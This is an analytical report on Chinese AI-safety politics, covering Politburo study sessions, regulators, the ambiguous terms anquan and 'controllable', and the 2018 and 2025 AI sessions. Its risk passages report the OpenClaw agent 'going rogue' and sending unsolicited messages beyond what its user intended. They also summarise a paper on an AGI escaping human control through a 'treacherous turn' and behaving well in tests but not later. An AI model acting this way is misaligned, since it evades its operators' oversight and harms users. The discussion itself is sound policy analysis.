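# AI safety in Chinese politics: study sessions, expert advice and what the leadership worries about

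## The institutions and words needed to follow Chinese AI policy

AI safety is the effort to prevent artificial intelligence from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. China's top Communist Party leaders take a direct interest in it. The Politburo, the party's senior decision-making body, held closed study sessions on AI in 2018 and 2025, and Xi Jinping, who leads both party and state, gave a public speech on AI at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. The official Chinese text for all three events includes the demand that AI be "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控).

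He could mean several different dangers. A chatbot that insults the party would fail that test, as would a program that helps a swindler fake a relative's voice, a model that coaches a terrorist through making a nerve agent, or a system that stops obeying its operators. Even a data centre full of American chips might fail it, on one common meaning of "controllable". To judge how far Beijing's concern reaches beyond censorship and public order, readers first need to know who issues such phrases and what the words can mean.

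### Who decides what

China has a party hierarchy and a state hierarchy, and the party's ranks higher. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, describes both in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* He writes that the party holds real political power and exercises it through direct reporting lines and party committees inside state bodies. Xi leads the party as general secretary. The Politburo consists of some two dozen senior officials, a handful of whom form its higher-ranking Standing Committee. These leaders set the direction of policy and approve what others draft, but they seldom work on the details of regulations.

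Premier Li Qiang heads the State Council, China's cabinet. It issued the two big plans for developing AI, the New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017 and the "AI+" plan of 2025, which aims to spread AI through the economy. Some documents carry the authority of both the party and the state. In October 2026, for example, the State Council and the party's Central Committee, the larger body that formally elects the Politburo, jointly issued 19 measures on technology and industry, according to *China issues guidelines on developing new quality productive forces* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua.

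Regulation happens a level further down, and the main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). It is both a state agency and the office of a party body, the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, has replaced Xi as the commission's chair. The CAC has led on China's binding AI rules, which cover recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI-made content. It also set up the registration and testing that models go through before release. Its main subject is online content, which matters when interpreting what it says about safety.

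The industry ministry (the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, or MIIT) oversees industrial uses of AI. It co-signs the CAC's rules and does much of the technical work behind them, often through the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the ministry that also tests and certifies products. The regulatory news service MLex reported in *China MIIT think tank plans AI ethics-review center as oversight expands* (2026) that CAICT is preparing a centre to review the ethics of AI projects and advise companies.

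TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, works under the CAC. Its standards turn broad legal duties into specific requirements that engineers can check. It published an AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding catalogue of risks and countermeasures, in 2024 and a second version in 2025. It has since set up a working group on AI safety.

Sheehan has heard that, after ChatGPT appeared, the leadership gave the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, the job of coordinating AI policy across the ministries. The leadership did not announce this, and he cannot tell how well the coordination works. He describes parts of his map as informed speculation. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that the May 2026 guidelines on AI agents came from the CAC, the planning agency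 and others, so readers cannot safely credit a phrase in them to any one office.

### Anquan and "controllable"

Anquan (安全) means both "safety" and "security". English speakers tend to use "safety" when talking about accidents and faulty machines, and "security" when talking about enemies. Chinese writers can be just as exact by adding a word, as in "national anquan" or "content anquan", but slogans usually leave it out.

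In a July 2026 speech, Xi asked 当算法参与决策,安全如何保障? The word 安全 can mean either "security" or "safety". The official bilingual text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), translates the question as "How to ensure security when algorithm is part of decision making?" A machine translation edited by the newsletter Sinocism, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), has "how is safety to be guaranteed?" The official wording suggests someone tampering with the algorithm or stealing its data. Sinocism's suggests an algorithm that refuses a patient treatment or steers a car into a wall without anyone attacking it. The neighbouring sentences, on thinking machines and ethics, don't settle which meaning Xi intended.

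The official translators were also inconsistent. Elsewhere in the speech they translated anquan as "secure", but they translated the three-part formula as "safe, secure and controllable", which seems to use two English words for anquan and omit "reliable".

Translators disagree because English makes them choose between "safe" and "secure", and the choice depends on what they think the speaker fears. DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, published the formula as "secure, reliable, and controllable" in 2018 but used "safe" in 2025. An editor's note in its *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI* acknowledges that the English is rarely perfect. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, writes "safety/security" where the context doesn't show which is meant.

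The translations reflect a disagreement about what Chinese officials mean by AI "safety". Sheehan told the China Media Project, a research group that studies the party's language, that officials used to mean mostly ideological and content control, and that some have begun to use the word in something closer to the Western sense. Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, is more cautious, citing a 2025 CAC standard that requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and guard against 31 listed risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". The standard is strong evidence of what the CAC wants from chatbots but weaker evidence of the Politburo's concerns, because a content regulator would put content first whatever else its superiors worried about.

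Officials can also use the word very broadly. Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, wrote in a CAC magazine that AI affects political security, cybersecurity, espionage, data protection, social governance and military affairs, among other things. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) summarises the article, which covers concerns ranging from hostile forces spreading political rumours to AI that helps people find weaknesses in computer systems.

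"Controllable" (kekong, 可控) is, if anything, more ambiguous. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a Berlin think tank, notes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that "control" may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. It can also mean human control over what an AI system does. Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), the official summary of the session, uses the word in two of these senses. Xi first calls for "autonomously controllable" AI hardware and software, meaning a supply that foreigners cannot cut off. He later calls for the "safety, reliability, and controllability of AI" itself, along with early warning and emergency response.

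Later rules also use "controllable" in both senses. Guidelines from June 2026 encourage banks and insurers to build "independently controllable" computing infrastructure, which is the supply sense (China Daily, 2026). The trial rules on ethics review that ten departments issued in April 2026 include "controllability and trustworthiness" among the things reviewers should examine, which sounds closer to human control (Xinhua, *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance*, 2026). The difference matters in practice because a model that doesn't follow its operators' instructions could still run on chips that are controllable in the supply sense.

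"Loss of control" (shikong, 失控) is narrower and means AI systems acting outside human direction in ways people cannot readily correct. The July 2026 speech contains this term too, and a plain demand that AI always remain under human control.

### Four families of risk

Chinese officials and their advisers raise four kinds of danger. TC260's Framework 2.0 gives examples of three of them, and *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) analyses the framework in detail.

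1. Political content and social stability. Sample test questions that Colville found, written partly by a body that helped draft the CAC standard, treat talk of Taiwan's democratization as "undermining national unity".
2. Ordinary harms, such as fraud, privacy breaches and harm to minors. The framework's authors worry, for instance, that people will grow emotionally dependent on AI systems that imitate human company.
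3. Misuse for weapons or cyberattacks. The framework includes a warning that terrorists may obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons through AI.
4. Loss of control. The framework's authors propose circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

State concern with ordinary harms, misuse or loss of control counts as going beyond social control, but concern with political content does not. This is a low standard, since a government could meet it by passing a privacy law without ever considering whether AI might escape its operators' control, so each kind of concern needs to be assessed separately. Misuse and loss of control mostly concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at any given time.

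Some risks don't fit neatly into one category. Job losses count as an ordinary harm, but a party worried about unrest has its own reasons to fear unemployment. Wording can also mislead. One passage of the framework covers "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of weapons, but it is about dangerous knowledge reaching extremists, which is misuse. Anyone who classified the passage by searching for that phrase would put it in the wrong category.

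Events are harder to sort than documents. After earthquakes in Tibet and Qinghai in January 2025, some social media accounts posted old photographs and AI-generated pictures, including one of a buried boy, and asked for donations. Police detained several people, according to *AI-generated images fuel earthquake misinformation* (2025), an entry in the AI incident monitor of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Another entry, *China Detains and Penalizes Individuals for AI-Generated Flood Disaster Misinformation* (2026), reports that in July 2026 the authorities detained four people and penalised 23 others over AI-made flood content that caused panic and disrupted emergency work in several provinces.

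AI-made rumours can do ordinary harm. Using a fake picture to collect donations is fraud, and delaying a rescue can kill people. But a state that punishes rumours is also protecting its control over what the public believes. In a China Daily report on a fabricated concert-hall fire and similar cases, the internet regulator of Shanxi province stressed that AI-made rumours are realistic and spread fast, which makes public panic likely. Many governments without censors would also arrest someone for donation fraud, so the detentions alone don't show why the state punishes rumours.

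The second case involves an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own once a user gives it access. In March 2026, Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies warned staff against installing the open-source agent OpenClaw on office devices. Invezz's *China warns state staff over OpenClaw AI agent security risks* (2026), which draws on Reuters, reports that regulators feared the agent could leak, delete or misuse sensitive data.

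If such an agent leaked a ministry's files, the leak would be a privacy breach if the files held citizens' records. It would be a cyberattack if a foreign spy had hijacked the agent through a malicious plugin. If nobody had hijacked the agent and it sent files its user never meant to send, that would be a loss of control, but a much smaller one than an agent that people cannot readily correct, because the owner could still switch it off. *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns* (The Online Citizen, 2026) describes a similar case, in which one user reported that OpenClaw "went rogue" and sent hundreds of unsolicited messages after gaining access to iMessage.

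Official wording helps somewhat in sorting responses to AI risk. The fairest way is to sort each response by the harms it names, placing it under several families if it names several. For example, the Ministry of State Security's manual for OpenClaw users, which MLex summarised in *China warns users of risks from 'OpenClaw' AI agent, urges tighter controls* (2026), mentions the agent's autonomy but ties the danger to what happens if the tool is compromised, so cyberattack is the closest fit.

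### Words, rules, money and conduct

The Chinese leadership publishes its conclusions but very little of the reasoning behind them, so outsiders rely on indirect evidence. Official statements are the most plentiful kind and the easiest to produce. They do matter inside the system. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute, writing in the DigiChina forum on the 2025 study session, notes that Xi uses such occasions to tell the bureaucracy what he prefers. But officials also write for foreign audiences, and the meaning of a slogan can shift over the years while its wording stays the same.

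Rules burden companies and someone has to enforce them, so they are better evidence that the state is serious. A regulator can list forbidden answers far more easily than it can define a test for a system that might escape its operators, so a missing rule may reflect the lack of a workable test as much as a lack of concern. A single rule can also address several kinds of concern. For example, the draft of MIIT's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* required review committees to confirm that a technology neither endangers human lives nor undermines the party-led social order, according to a summary by the translators at Georgetown University.

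Spending shows priorities, because the same money could have bought chips. But anquan can mean safety or security, so a grant for "AI anquan" could pay for censorship filters or for research on loss of control, and you can't tell which from the title alone.

The state's actions are the best evidence of how seriously it takes safety when they require it to give up something it wants, for example by delaying a model or sharing test results with a rival. Even then, motives are mixed. In 2023 China signed the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on the risks of frontier AI. Sheehan points out that signing placed no new requirements on Beijing and kept China in a conversation its officials feared being excluded from.

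## How a Politburo study session works and what its record can show

A Politburo study session (集体学习) lasts about two hours. The members usually hear a lecture by an expert or official, discuss it, and listen to a speech by the general secretary. Xinhua then publishes a summary, which analysts call the readout, usually within a day. Nearly everything outsiders know about a session comes from the readout, so it helps to know who prepares the meeting and how much the editors cut.

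### From topic to readout

Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, set up the sessions shortly after he became general secretary in 2002. An anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, writes that Hu used them to consolidate his power and promote his policies. According to the same contributor, the general secretary's priorities determine the topic, which may be anything from foreign policy to Marxist theory. Party functionaries then choose a lecturer and revise the lecture with that person until it fits what the leader wants. One professor, who lectured on historical materialism in 2013, reported that the preparation took more than three months. Lecturers may go through up to three dress rehearsals.

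These details come from one unnamed writer, and the three-month figure from a single lecture, so they are only a rough guide. The figure does fit the timing of the January 2026 session on "future industries", which came three months after the party's Central Committee named those industries at its Fourth Plenum in October 2025.

People's Daily Online's official list of the current Politburo's study sessions, *二十届中央政治局集体学习*, had 24 entries in July 2026. At four of these sessions, Politburo members gave the talks themselves. Of the lecturers at the other twenty, eight were professors or university heads, nine worked at schools or research institutes belonging to the party, the state or the army, and three were serving officials. ChinaTalk's contributor believes that lecturers under Xi have increasingly come from inside the party-state. A list covering a single Politburo can't confirm a trend,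 but it is consistent with one, since twelve of the twenty lecturers were officials or worked at these party, state or army institutions.

Every lecturer on the list also offered "work recommendations" (工作建议), but the list doesn't include the recommendations themselves. It contains even less about the discussions. For all twenty lectures, it has practically the same sentence, which is that the comrades of the Politburo listened attentively and held a discussion. The wording would presumably be the same even if a member had rejected everything the lecturer said.

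Most of a readout paraphrases the general secretary's closing speech. People who don't read Chinese may get even less. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), an English version of that year's AI readout, notes that official media supplied considerably less detail in English.

The party's main journal, Qiushi ("Seeking Truth"), sometimes prints the speech itself months later. Other speeches take much longer to appear, and then only in part. A June 2026 collection of Xi's writings on party-building contains parts of his speeches at study sessions in November 2012 and June 2014, according to Xinhua's *《习近平党建文选》第一卷、第二卷主要篇目介绍* (2026). Some texts in the collection had never been public, though Xinhua doesn't specify which.

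### How many sessions concern technology

Analysts often treat the choice of topic as evidence of what the leadership cares about. Sessions have become less frequent, with nine on the official list for 2023 and five for 2025. Trivium China's *Politburo gets marching orders for building "future industries"* (2026) calculated that the current Politburo had devoted roughly a quarter of its sessions to technology, up from around 15% between 2018 and 2023, but didn't explain how the sessions were counted.

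Anyone can repeat the count from the official list, but the result depends on the rule for including a session. A strict rule counts only sessions whose titles name scientific research, a technology, or industries that depend on new technology, and four qualify. A looser rule adds two whose subjects have a plausible link to technology.

| Session | Date | Topic | Lecturer | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
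| 3rd | 21 February 2023 | Basic research | Gong Qihuang, Peking University | Strict |
| 11th | 31 January 2024 | High-quality development | None; members spoke | Loose |
| 12th | 29 February 2024 | New energy technology and energy security | Liu Jizhen, Chinese Academy of Engineering | Strict |
| 20th | 25 April 2025 | Development and regulation of AI | Zheng Nanning, Xi'an Jiaotong University | Strict |
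| 23rd | 28 November 2025 | Governance of the "online ecosystem" | Shi Jianzhong, China University of Political Science and Law | Loose |
| 24th | 30 January 2026 | Future industries | Yu Xiaohui, CAICT | Strict |

When Trivium published its figure on 2 February 2026, the list would have had 23 entries. Four of them (17%) count under the strict rule and six (26%) under the loose one, so Trivium's figure of a quarter matches the loose count. The strict share is only slightly above the 15% that Trivium gives for earlier years, although a proper comparison would require recounting those years by the same rule. Trivium's two periods also overlap, because the current Politburo took office in October 2022.

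Neither of the two extra sessions is a convincing addition. "High-quality development" is a slogan for the whole economy, although Xi presented AI as a driver of it in 2018. The online ecosystem, the subject of the November 2025 session, is largely about what people post and read, so the session is better evidence of interest in content control than in technology.

Even the strict four are debatable. Huanqiu's *时政新闻眼丨中央政治局今年第二次集体学习,为何聚焦提高这一能力?* places the energy session under anquan, together with a 2025 session on public safety, but doesn't mention the AI session in that connection.

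Judging similarly by title, five sessions were about party doctrine and discipline, one more than were about technology on the strict count. AI appears in only one title, but Xi also talks about it in sessions on other subjects. At a session on defence in July 2026, he called for more military use of unmanned intelligent technology, according to Xinhua's *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十七次集体学习时强调 强化政治引领 深化创新发展 高质量推进国防和军队现代化* (2026).

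The list also jumps from the 12th session to the 14th without explanation. Either the editors made a mistake or the leaders held a 13th session and chose not to publicise it.

### One speech in two versions

Outsiders can compare the readout of the 30 January 2026 session with a published text of Xi's speech. The subject was future industries, and Xi named six fields as the main targets for the next five years: quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces, embodied intelligence (AI in robots and other machines) and 6G mobile networks. The lecturer, Yu Xiaohui, came from CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank.

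Xinhua's readout appeared the next day. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published it in Chinese and English as *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*. Near the end, Xi calls for balancing development and security, exploring effective regulation, and guarding against "related risks" (相关风险), which he doesn't name. The three takeaways that CSIS drew from the readout concern coordination between industries, the role of companies, and policy support. None concerns risk, which the readout mentions only in that brief phrase.

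Qiushi published the speech in June, four months after the session. The passage on regulation in *前瞻布局和发展未来产业* (Xi 2026) begins and ends much like the one in the readout. In place of the six characters, however, Xi calls for systems of technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, repeating a formula from the AI session of April 2025. He also wants officials to prepare for new kinds of risk, and gives technological loss of control, ethical failure and data abuse (技术失控、伦理失范、数据滥用) as examples.

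Data abuse belongs with ordinary harms, and ethical failure probably does too, though the phrase is vague. Loss of control is harder to classify. It may refer to AI, since Xi used the same word, shikong, again in his July 2026 speech on AI, and embodied intelligence is one of the six fields. But this speech also covers biomanufacturing and fusion, so "technological loss of control" could equally mean an engineered microbe escaping from a factory. The passage is therefore good evidence that Xi worries about losing control of new technologies, but somewhat weaker evidence that he had AI in mind. He doesn't mention political content or weapons among the examples.

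The editors may have cut the phrase from the readout to save space. The published speech is about twice as long as the readout, and the cuts fall throughout. In Sinocism's English translation, *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (2026), Xi admits that China still has plenty of "shortcomings and weak spots", warns local governments against copying fashionable projects and "burning money", and calls for state-owned companies under the central government to become the "main force" in these industries. The readout omits all of this. The editors may instead have thought the phrase too alarming for a text meant to encourage investment. Similar caution could explain why they cut the shortcomings, but it would hardly explain why they cut the passage on state companies, which is politically very safe.

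Without the missing passages, readers could misjudge industrial policy as well as risk. Soon after the session, Trivium concluded that Beijing was giving up on picking winners and would increasingly channel support through shared platforms instead of individual firms. The fuller text makes that harder to believe, since Xi wants the state to back its own companies in particular and to use government procurement to help new products.

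Qiushi identifies its text as Xi's speech of 30 January, but no recording is public, and his staff had four months to revise it. They could have added the sentence on loss of control in the spring. In that case, we would not know whether Xi raised the concern with the Politburo in January, only that he was willing to publish it under his name by June.

A topic's absence from a readout is only weak evidence that nobody discussed it at the session. An analyst who searched the January readout for shikong, found nothing and concluded that Xi hadn't raised the matter would probably have been wrong. Similarly, the readout of the July 2026 defence session doesn't mention keeping unmanned weapons under human control, but we can infer very little from that.

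Words that do appear in a summary are stronger evidence than omissions, because the editors chose to include them despite having little space. Omissions are better evidence of what lower officials heard than of what was said at the session. A city official who read Xinhua's summary in February 2026 learned only that there were "related risks" to guard against, unless an internal document went further. So if Xi voiced concern about loss of control at that session, most of the bureaucracy had no public instruction to act on it for four months.

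### Do sessions inform, announce or predict?

In 2007 the scholar Yiyi Lu, quoted by DigiChina, described the sessions as meetings at which top experts lecture the Politburo on their own subjects. Lu said the sessions are also used to send signals to lower officials, forge consensus among the leaders, help carry out policy and build the leaders' image. Analysts who see a session mainly as a lesson will wonder what the expert taught the leaders, while those who see it mainly as a signal will pay more attention to the wording of the readout.

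In the Qiushi text, Xi tells officials at every level to study, and repeats an earlier warning that leaders who don't follow changes in technology are like blind men feeling an elephant. The two dozen politicians probably learned something from an afternoon with a specialist, since few of them can know much about quantum computing.

But because of the preparation, the lecture is unlikely to surprise Xi. ChinaTalk's contributor thinks officials choose lecturers more to tell Xi what he expects than to bring him something new. Xi's published speech from January 2026 fits that view. It has five headed points and doesn't mention Yu Xiaohui or his recommendations, so Xi's staff had probably drafted most of it before Yu spoke. If Yu influenced the speech, he more likely did so during the months of preparation, when he and the party's staff would have been exchanging drafts. The other Politburo members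 may have learned more from the lecture than Xi did.

The evidence that sessions announce existing decisions is stronger. The six fields in Xi's January speech came from the Fourth Plenum. When the Politburo studied disaster prevention in April 2026, Huanqiu explained the choice of topic by pointing to targets already in the new five-year plan. The 2018 AI session came more than a year after the government's AI development plan, and the lecturer, Gao Wen, already sat on a committee set up to help implement it.

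ChinaTalk's contributor likewise thinks sessions serve to settle and broadcast the leader's views, and seldom to try out new policy. Xi can still add to a policy whose direction is settled, so an announcement can contain news. The contributor found the 2025 language on monitoring and early warning much more specific than earlier policy statements on AI risk, though outsiders can't tell whether the leaders had agreed on that wording months before.

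It is harder to establish whether sessions predict policy. One of the two cases ChinaTalk offers is blockchain, the technology behind Bitcoin. The Politburo studied it in 2019, and in 2021 the industry ministry quoted that session in its "guiding opinions" on blockchain. The quotation shows that officials use Xi's remarks as authority for what they do, but not that the session changed what they did. Ministries write guidance on many technologies and officials quote Xi in most of what they write, so a similar document could have appeared within two years without the session.

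In the other case, the Politburo studied the governance of military affairs on 24 July 2023, with a lecture by Zhao Dongbin, head of an institute of military law. In hindsight the session looks like a warning, because a wave of purges followed. Nine generals lost their positions that December, and more lost theirs in 2024.

At least part of this has a simpler explanation, because China's army celebrates its founding on 1 August. The Politburo also held defence sessions on 30 July 2024 and 30 July 2026, and Xinhua pointed out that the 2026 session came just before the holiday. A military topic in late July is therefore unremarkable, although the holiday doesn't explain why the leaders chose "governance" in 2023 and border, coastal and air defence a year later. Xi called for a deeper fight against corruption at the 2026 session too, so a forecaster who treated such language as a sign of coming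 purges would predict them rather often. And if investigators were already looking into the generals in July 2023, the session signalled a decision that the leadership had at least partly made.

ChinaTalk's contributor writes that sessions only sometimes precede further action, but doesn't say how many led nowhere. Without that number, two striking cases can't show how well sessions predict policy. A fair test would take all nine sessions of 2023, decide in advance what counts as a sequel, and check each session two years later. Some sessions would almost certainly pass, because ministries regularly issue documents on subjects such as education, and one of them is bound to quote Xi. It is hard to imagine a sequel to others, such as the December 2024 session on how China governed its borderlands in the past. For AI, a rule that creates something Xi specifically asked for, such as a monitoring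 system or an emergency plan, would be a more convincing sequel than a quotation, especially if no ministry had been working on it beforehand.

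## The 2018 and 2025 study sessions on AI compared

The Politburo has held two study sessions on AI itself. The official topic of the first, on 31 October 2018, was the current state of AI and where it was heading. The topic of the second, on 25 April 2025, was "strengthening the development and supervision" of AI. Sessions take months to prepare, so supervision was probably on the agenda well before the lecturer or Xi spoke.

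ChinaTalk's contributor notes that each session came roughly two and a half years after a foreign breakthrough. The program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the contributor thinks the Chinese company DeepSeek influenced the 2025 timing more. DeepSeek's models of December 2024 and January 2025 caught the leadership's attention, and a few months of preparation from January would put the session in April.

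### Theme by theme

The 2018 readout is about 1,230 words long in DigiChina's translation. Xinhua's 2025 readout is much shorter, at about 720 words in the English version from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

| Theme | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | AI as a "lead goose" that pulls the economy along | AI to upgrade old industries and open up new ones |
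| Self-reliance | Core technologies in China's own hands | The same, with chips and foundational software named |
| Applications | Schools, hospitals, elder care, smart cities, public security | Industry and scientific research, with companies in the lead |
| Risk | "Potential risks" to analyse and prevent | "Unprecedented risks and challenges"; monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
| Law | Research on legal and ethical questions; new laws | Faster work on laws, policies, rules for applications and ethical norms |
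| International cooperation | Nothing | Help for poorer countries; shared standards and a global governance framework |
| "Safe, reliable and controllable" | Yes | Yes |

Xi's case for growth barely changed. In both years he called AI a strategic technology and wanted it to modernise existing industries.

Xi was more specific about self-reliance in the second session. By 2025 the United States and its allies had restricted China's access to advanced chips for more than two years, and he asked for a concentrated effort on high-end chips and foundational software. Sinocism took this as bad news for the American chipmaker Nvidia and good news for its Chinese rival Huawei. CSET's version lacks a sentence in the Chinese text where Xi admits to weaknesses in basic theory and core technologies, so its readers see him tell officials to face "disparities" without learning what they are.

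The applications changed more. In 2018 Xi wanted AI in education, medicine, housing, transport and care for old and disabled people. He also wanted officials to use it to predict what the public needed, and asked for its "deep application" in public security, which includes policing. None of this is in the 2025 readout, where Xi talks about data, computing power and an innovation system that companies lead. Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study* calls this the leadership's first explicit endorsement of company-led innovation, although in 2018 Xi already wanted the market to drive the technology.

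International cooperation is the only wholly new theme in 2025. In 2018 other countries appeared mainly as competitors. The final paragraph of the 2025 readout is all about cooperation. In it, Xi says AI can be an "international public good", a phrase that may have come from Chinese experts. He wants to help developing countries build up their technology and to agree on common rules and standards soon. He doesn't propose working with other countries on any particular danger. ChinaTalk's contributor suspects the common rules are meant largely to help Chinese AI spread abroad.

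### How much of each text concerns risk

In the English translations, the sentences on risk and law total 75 words in 2018 and 74 in 2025. Their share of the text rose from about 6% to about 10%, but only because the 2025 readout is much shorter. Counting characters in the Chinese text of 2025 gives a similar share, about 11%.

Xinhua devoted 35 words to risk in 2018 and 55 in 2025, not counting the passages on law and ethics. Nearly 20 of those 55, however, are about AI's opportunities and the need to understand its "trends and laws", so Xinhua gave the dangers of AI about as much room in 2025 as in 2018. International cooperation got 72 words, almost exactly as many as risk and law together.

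In 2018 those words came near the end of a very long paragraph on people's livelihoods, just after smart cities and policing. In 2025 they had their own paragraph.

The surrounding text also affects what "safe, reliable and controllable" probably means. Immediately before the phrase in 2018, Xi spoke of safeguarding "the interests of the people and national security", which makes "secure" the natural translation of anquan. In 2025 he didn't mention national security there, but called for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning of risks and respond to emergencies, so "safe" fits better. But the drafters may have reused an approved phrase without thinking about the difference.

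Xi applied "unprecedented" first to opportunities and then to risks, using a different Chinese word for each. The opportunities are ones that nobody has had before (前所未有), and the risks are ones that nobody has met before (前所未遇). The wording about risks is still stronger than the "potential risks" of 2018, since a risk one has met is no longer merely potential. But Chinese officials like balanced phrases, and a speechwriter could have changed the last character for style.

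Neither readout mentions a specific harm, such as forbidden speech, fraud, weapons or machines that escape control, so neither fits clearly into any of the four families of risk. An emergency response system sounds like preparation for a cyberattack or a dangerous malfunction, because a regulator wouldn't need one to make a company fix a chatbot that gives offensive answers. But officials could also use it against AI-made rumours during a flood.

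Some indirect evidence suggests that the 2025 paragraph wasn't mainly about content. The Politburo held a separate session on online content that November. In their introduction to Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025), CSET's translators conclude that Xi appeared to see AI more as a help to the party's control of the internet than as a threat to it. If he thought the same in April, it would be odd for him to have censorship in mind when warning of unprecedented risks. Still, the two sessions were seven months apart and had different purposes.

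### Where the 2025 wording came from

Much of the 2025 risk paragraph had already appeared elsewhere. CAICT and JD Explore Academy's *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021) pairs AI's "great opportunities" with "risks and challenges" in its preface, then cites the 2018 study session. Officials write this about many subjects, so Xi's staff did not necessarily take it from CAICT. The 2025 text added the word "unprecedented".

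In DigiChina's *Forum* on the 2025 session, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, traced the phrase about monitoring, early warning and emergency response. They found that the exact phrase was new but that similar mechanisms appeared in two earlier documents, the AI ethics guidelines of 2021 and the National Emergency Response Plan, which the government had revised in February 2025. They also mention the party's Third Plenum of July 2024, which called for oversight systems to ensure AI safety but gave none of this detail.

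ChinaTalk's contributor sees a closer match in papers that China's new AI safety body, CnAISDA, handed out at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. One of CnAISDA's aims was to set "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks to humans. The contributor concludes that the ideas of safety-minded scientists had reached the party's top leaders.

The only overlap between Xi's readout and CnAISDA's sentence is the words "early warning", and the readout has neither "catastrophic" nor "existential". A link between them would be an important finding, because CnAISDA's sentence is plainly about the gravest dangers. But an official who had just revised the emergency plan would have written of early warning and emergency response without reading a paper on AI, so the plan looks like the likelier source, or at least the simpler one. Both explanations could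 be true, since someone worried about runaway AI would also want a phrase that other departments already understood.

Whoever wrote it, the formula lasted. After the January 2026 speech in Qiushi, Xi used it again at the World AI Conference that July.

### Gao Wen and Zheng Nanning

The two lecturers are the only scientists known to have briefed the Politburo at sessions devoted to AI. Gao Wen, who spoke in 2018, is a computer scientist at Peking University, best known for his work on video compression. ChinaTalk's contributor identifies him as director of Shenzhen's Peng Cheng Laboratory, which has links to the military.

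Gao co-authored one of the earliest substantial Chinese papers on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, Liu Yuqing, Gao Wen and colleagues (2021) define AGI as a single system that can handle every kind of intelligent behaviour, whereas narrow AI needs a new system for each. They complain that Chinese researchers and companies concentrate on developing AI and give little attention to making AGI safe.

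They think part of the danger comes from not understanding how AI models work. If nobody can explain how a model reaches its answers, a hospital can judge the model's diagnoses only by how often they are right. Another source of danger is ordinary engineering failure, and their examples include a European rocket launch that failed because a number had more digits than the hardware could store. They worry most about "autonomous consciousness". They think an AGI could write the rules for its own development, improve itself repeatedly, and advance far beyond human understanding.

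Liu, Gao and colleagues rely heavily on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for what might happen next, citing it five times. A weak AI does as people tell it, but once it surpasses them, nobody can be sure that it will keep obeying. Bostrom calls the moment when it stops the "treacherous turn". Liu, Gao and colleagues also compare humanity to a client and an AGI to the agent it employs. They argue that because the agent can devise its own strategies, its behaviour in early tests is no guide to its later reliability. They conclude that if AI reaches an intelligence explosion, the default result is certain catastrophe (确定性灾难), which people must prevent by setting the right conditions beforehand.

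Their remedies include research on interpretability (finding out how a model reaches its answers), fixed limits on what an AGI may do, and a monitor that interrupts it when it acts against human values. They also want to choose the AGI's motives in advance, but they recognize that this is hard because a machine with the goal of keeping people smiling might just stimulate their facial muscles instead of making them happy.

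Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* rightly finds the remedies in the paper it discusses unconvincing. The paper presents consciousness as a source of danger in one place and as something to develop in another. It also calls evolutionary algorithms a feasible way to give AI human values, then explains in the next paragraph that copying the evolution of human values would be extremely difficult. The newsletter's writer finds the paper closer to a ramble than to a research plan. It is still clearly about loss of control, and mentions deepfakes and hacking only in passing.

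It is uncertain how much of the paper is Gao's own thinking. He is the last of seven authors, a place that often goes to a senior colleague. Huang Tiejun, listed just before him, had speculated about a machine "superbrain" as early as 2015, according to Logogram. Huang wrote or co-wrote four of the 23 works in the bibliography, and none is by Gao.

The Chinese Academy of Engineering, a state body that advises the government, paid for the work through a consulting project on the safety and "autonomously controllable" development of AI. So by 2021 Chinese scientists could write about machines turning on humanity with official money, which suggests some official tolerance of the subject. There is no sign that any Politburo member read the result.

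Zheng Nanning, who lectured at the 2025 session, works on computer vision and pattern recognition. In 1986 he and his former supervisor founded an institute for AI and robotics at Xi'an Jiaotong University, which Geopolitechs calls the first in China devoted to AI. He later became the university's president and started a national competition for self-driving vehicles.

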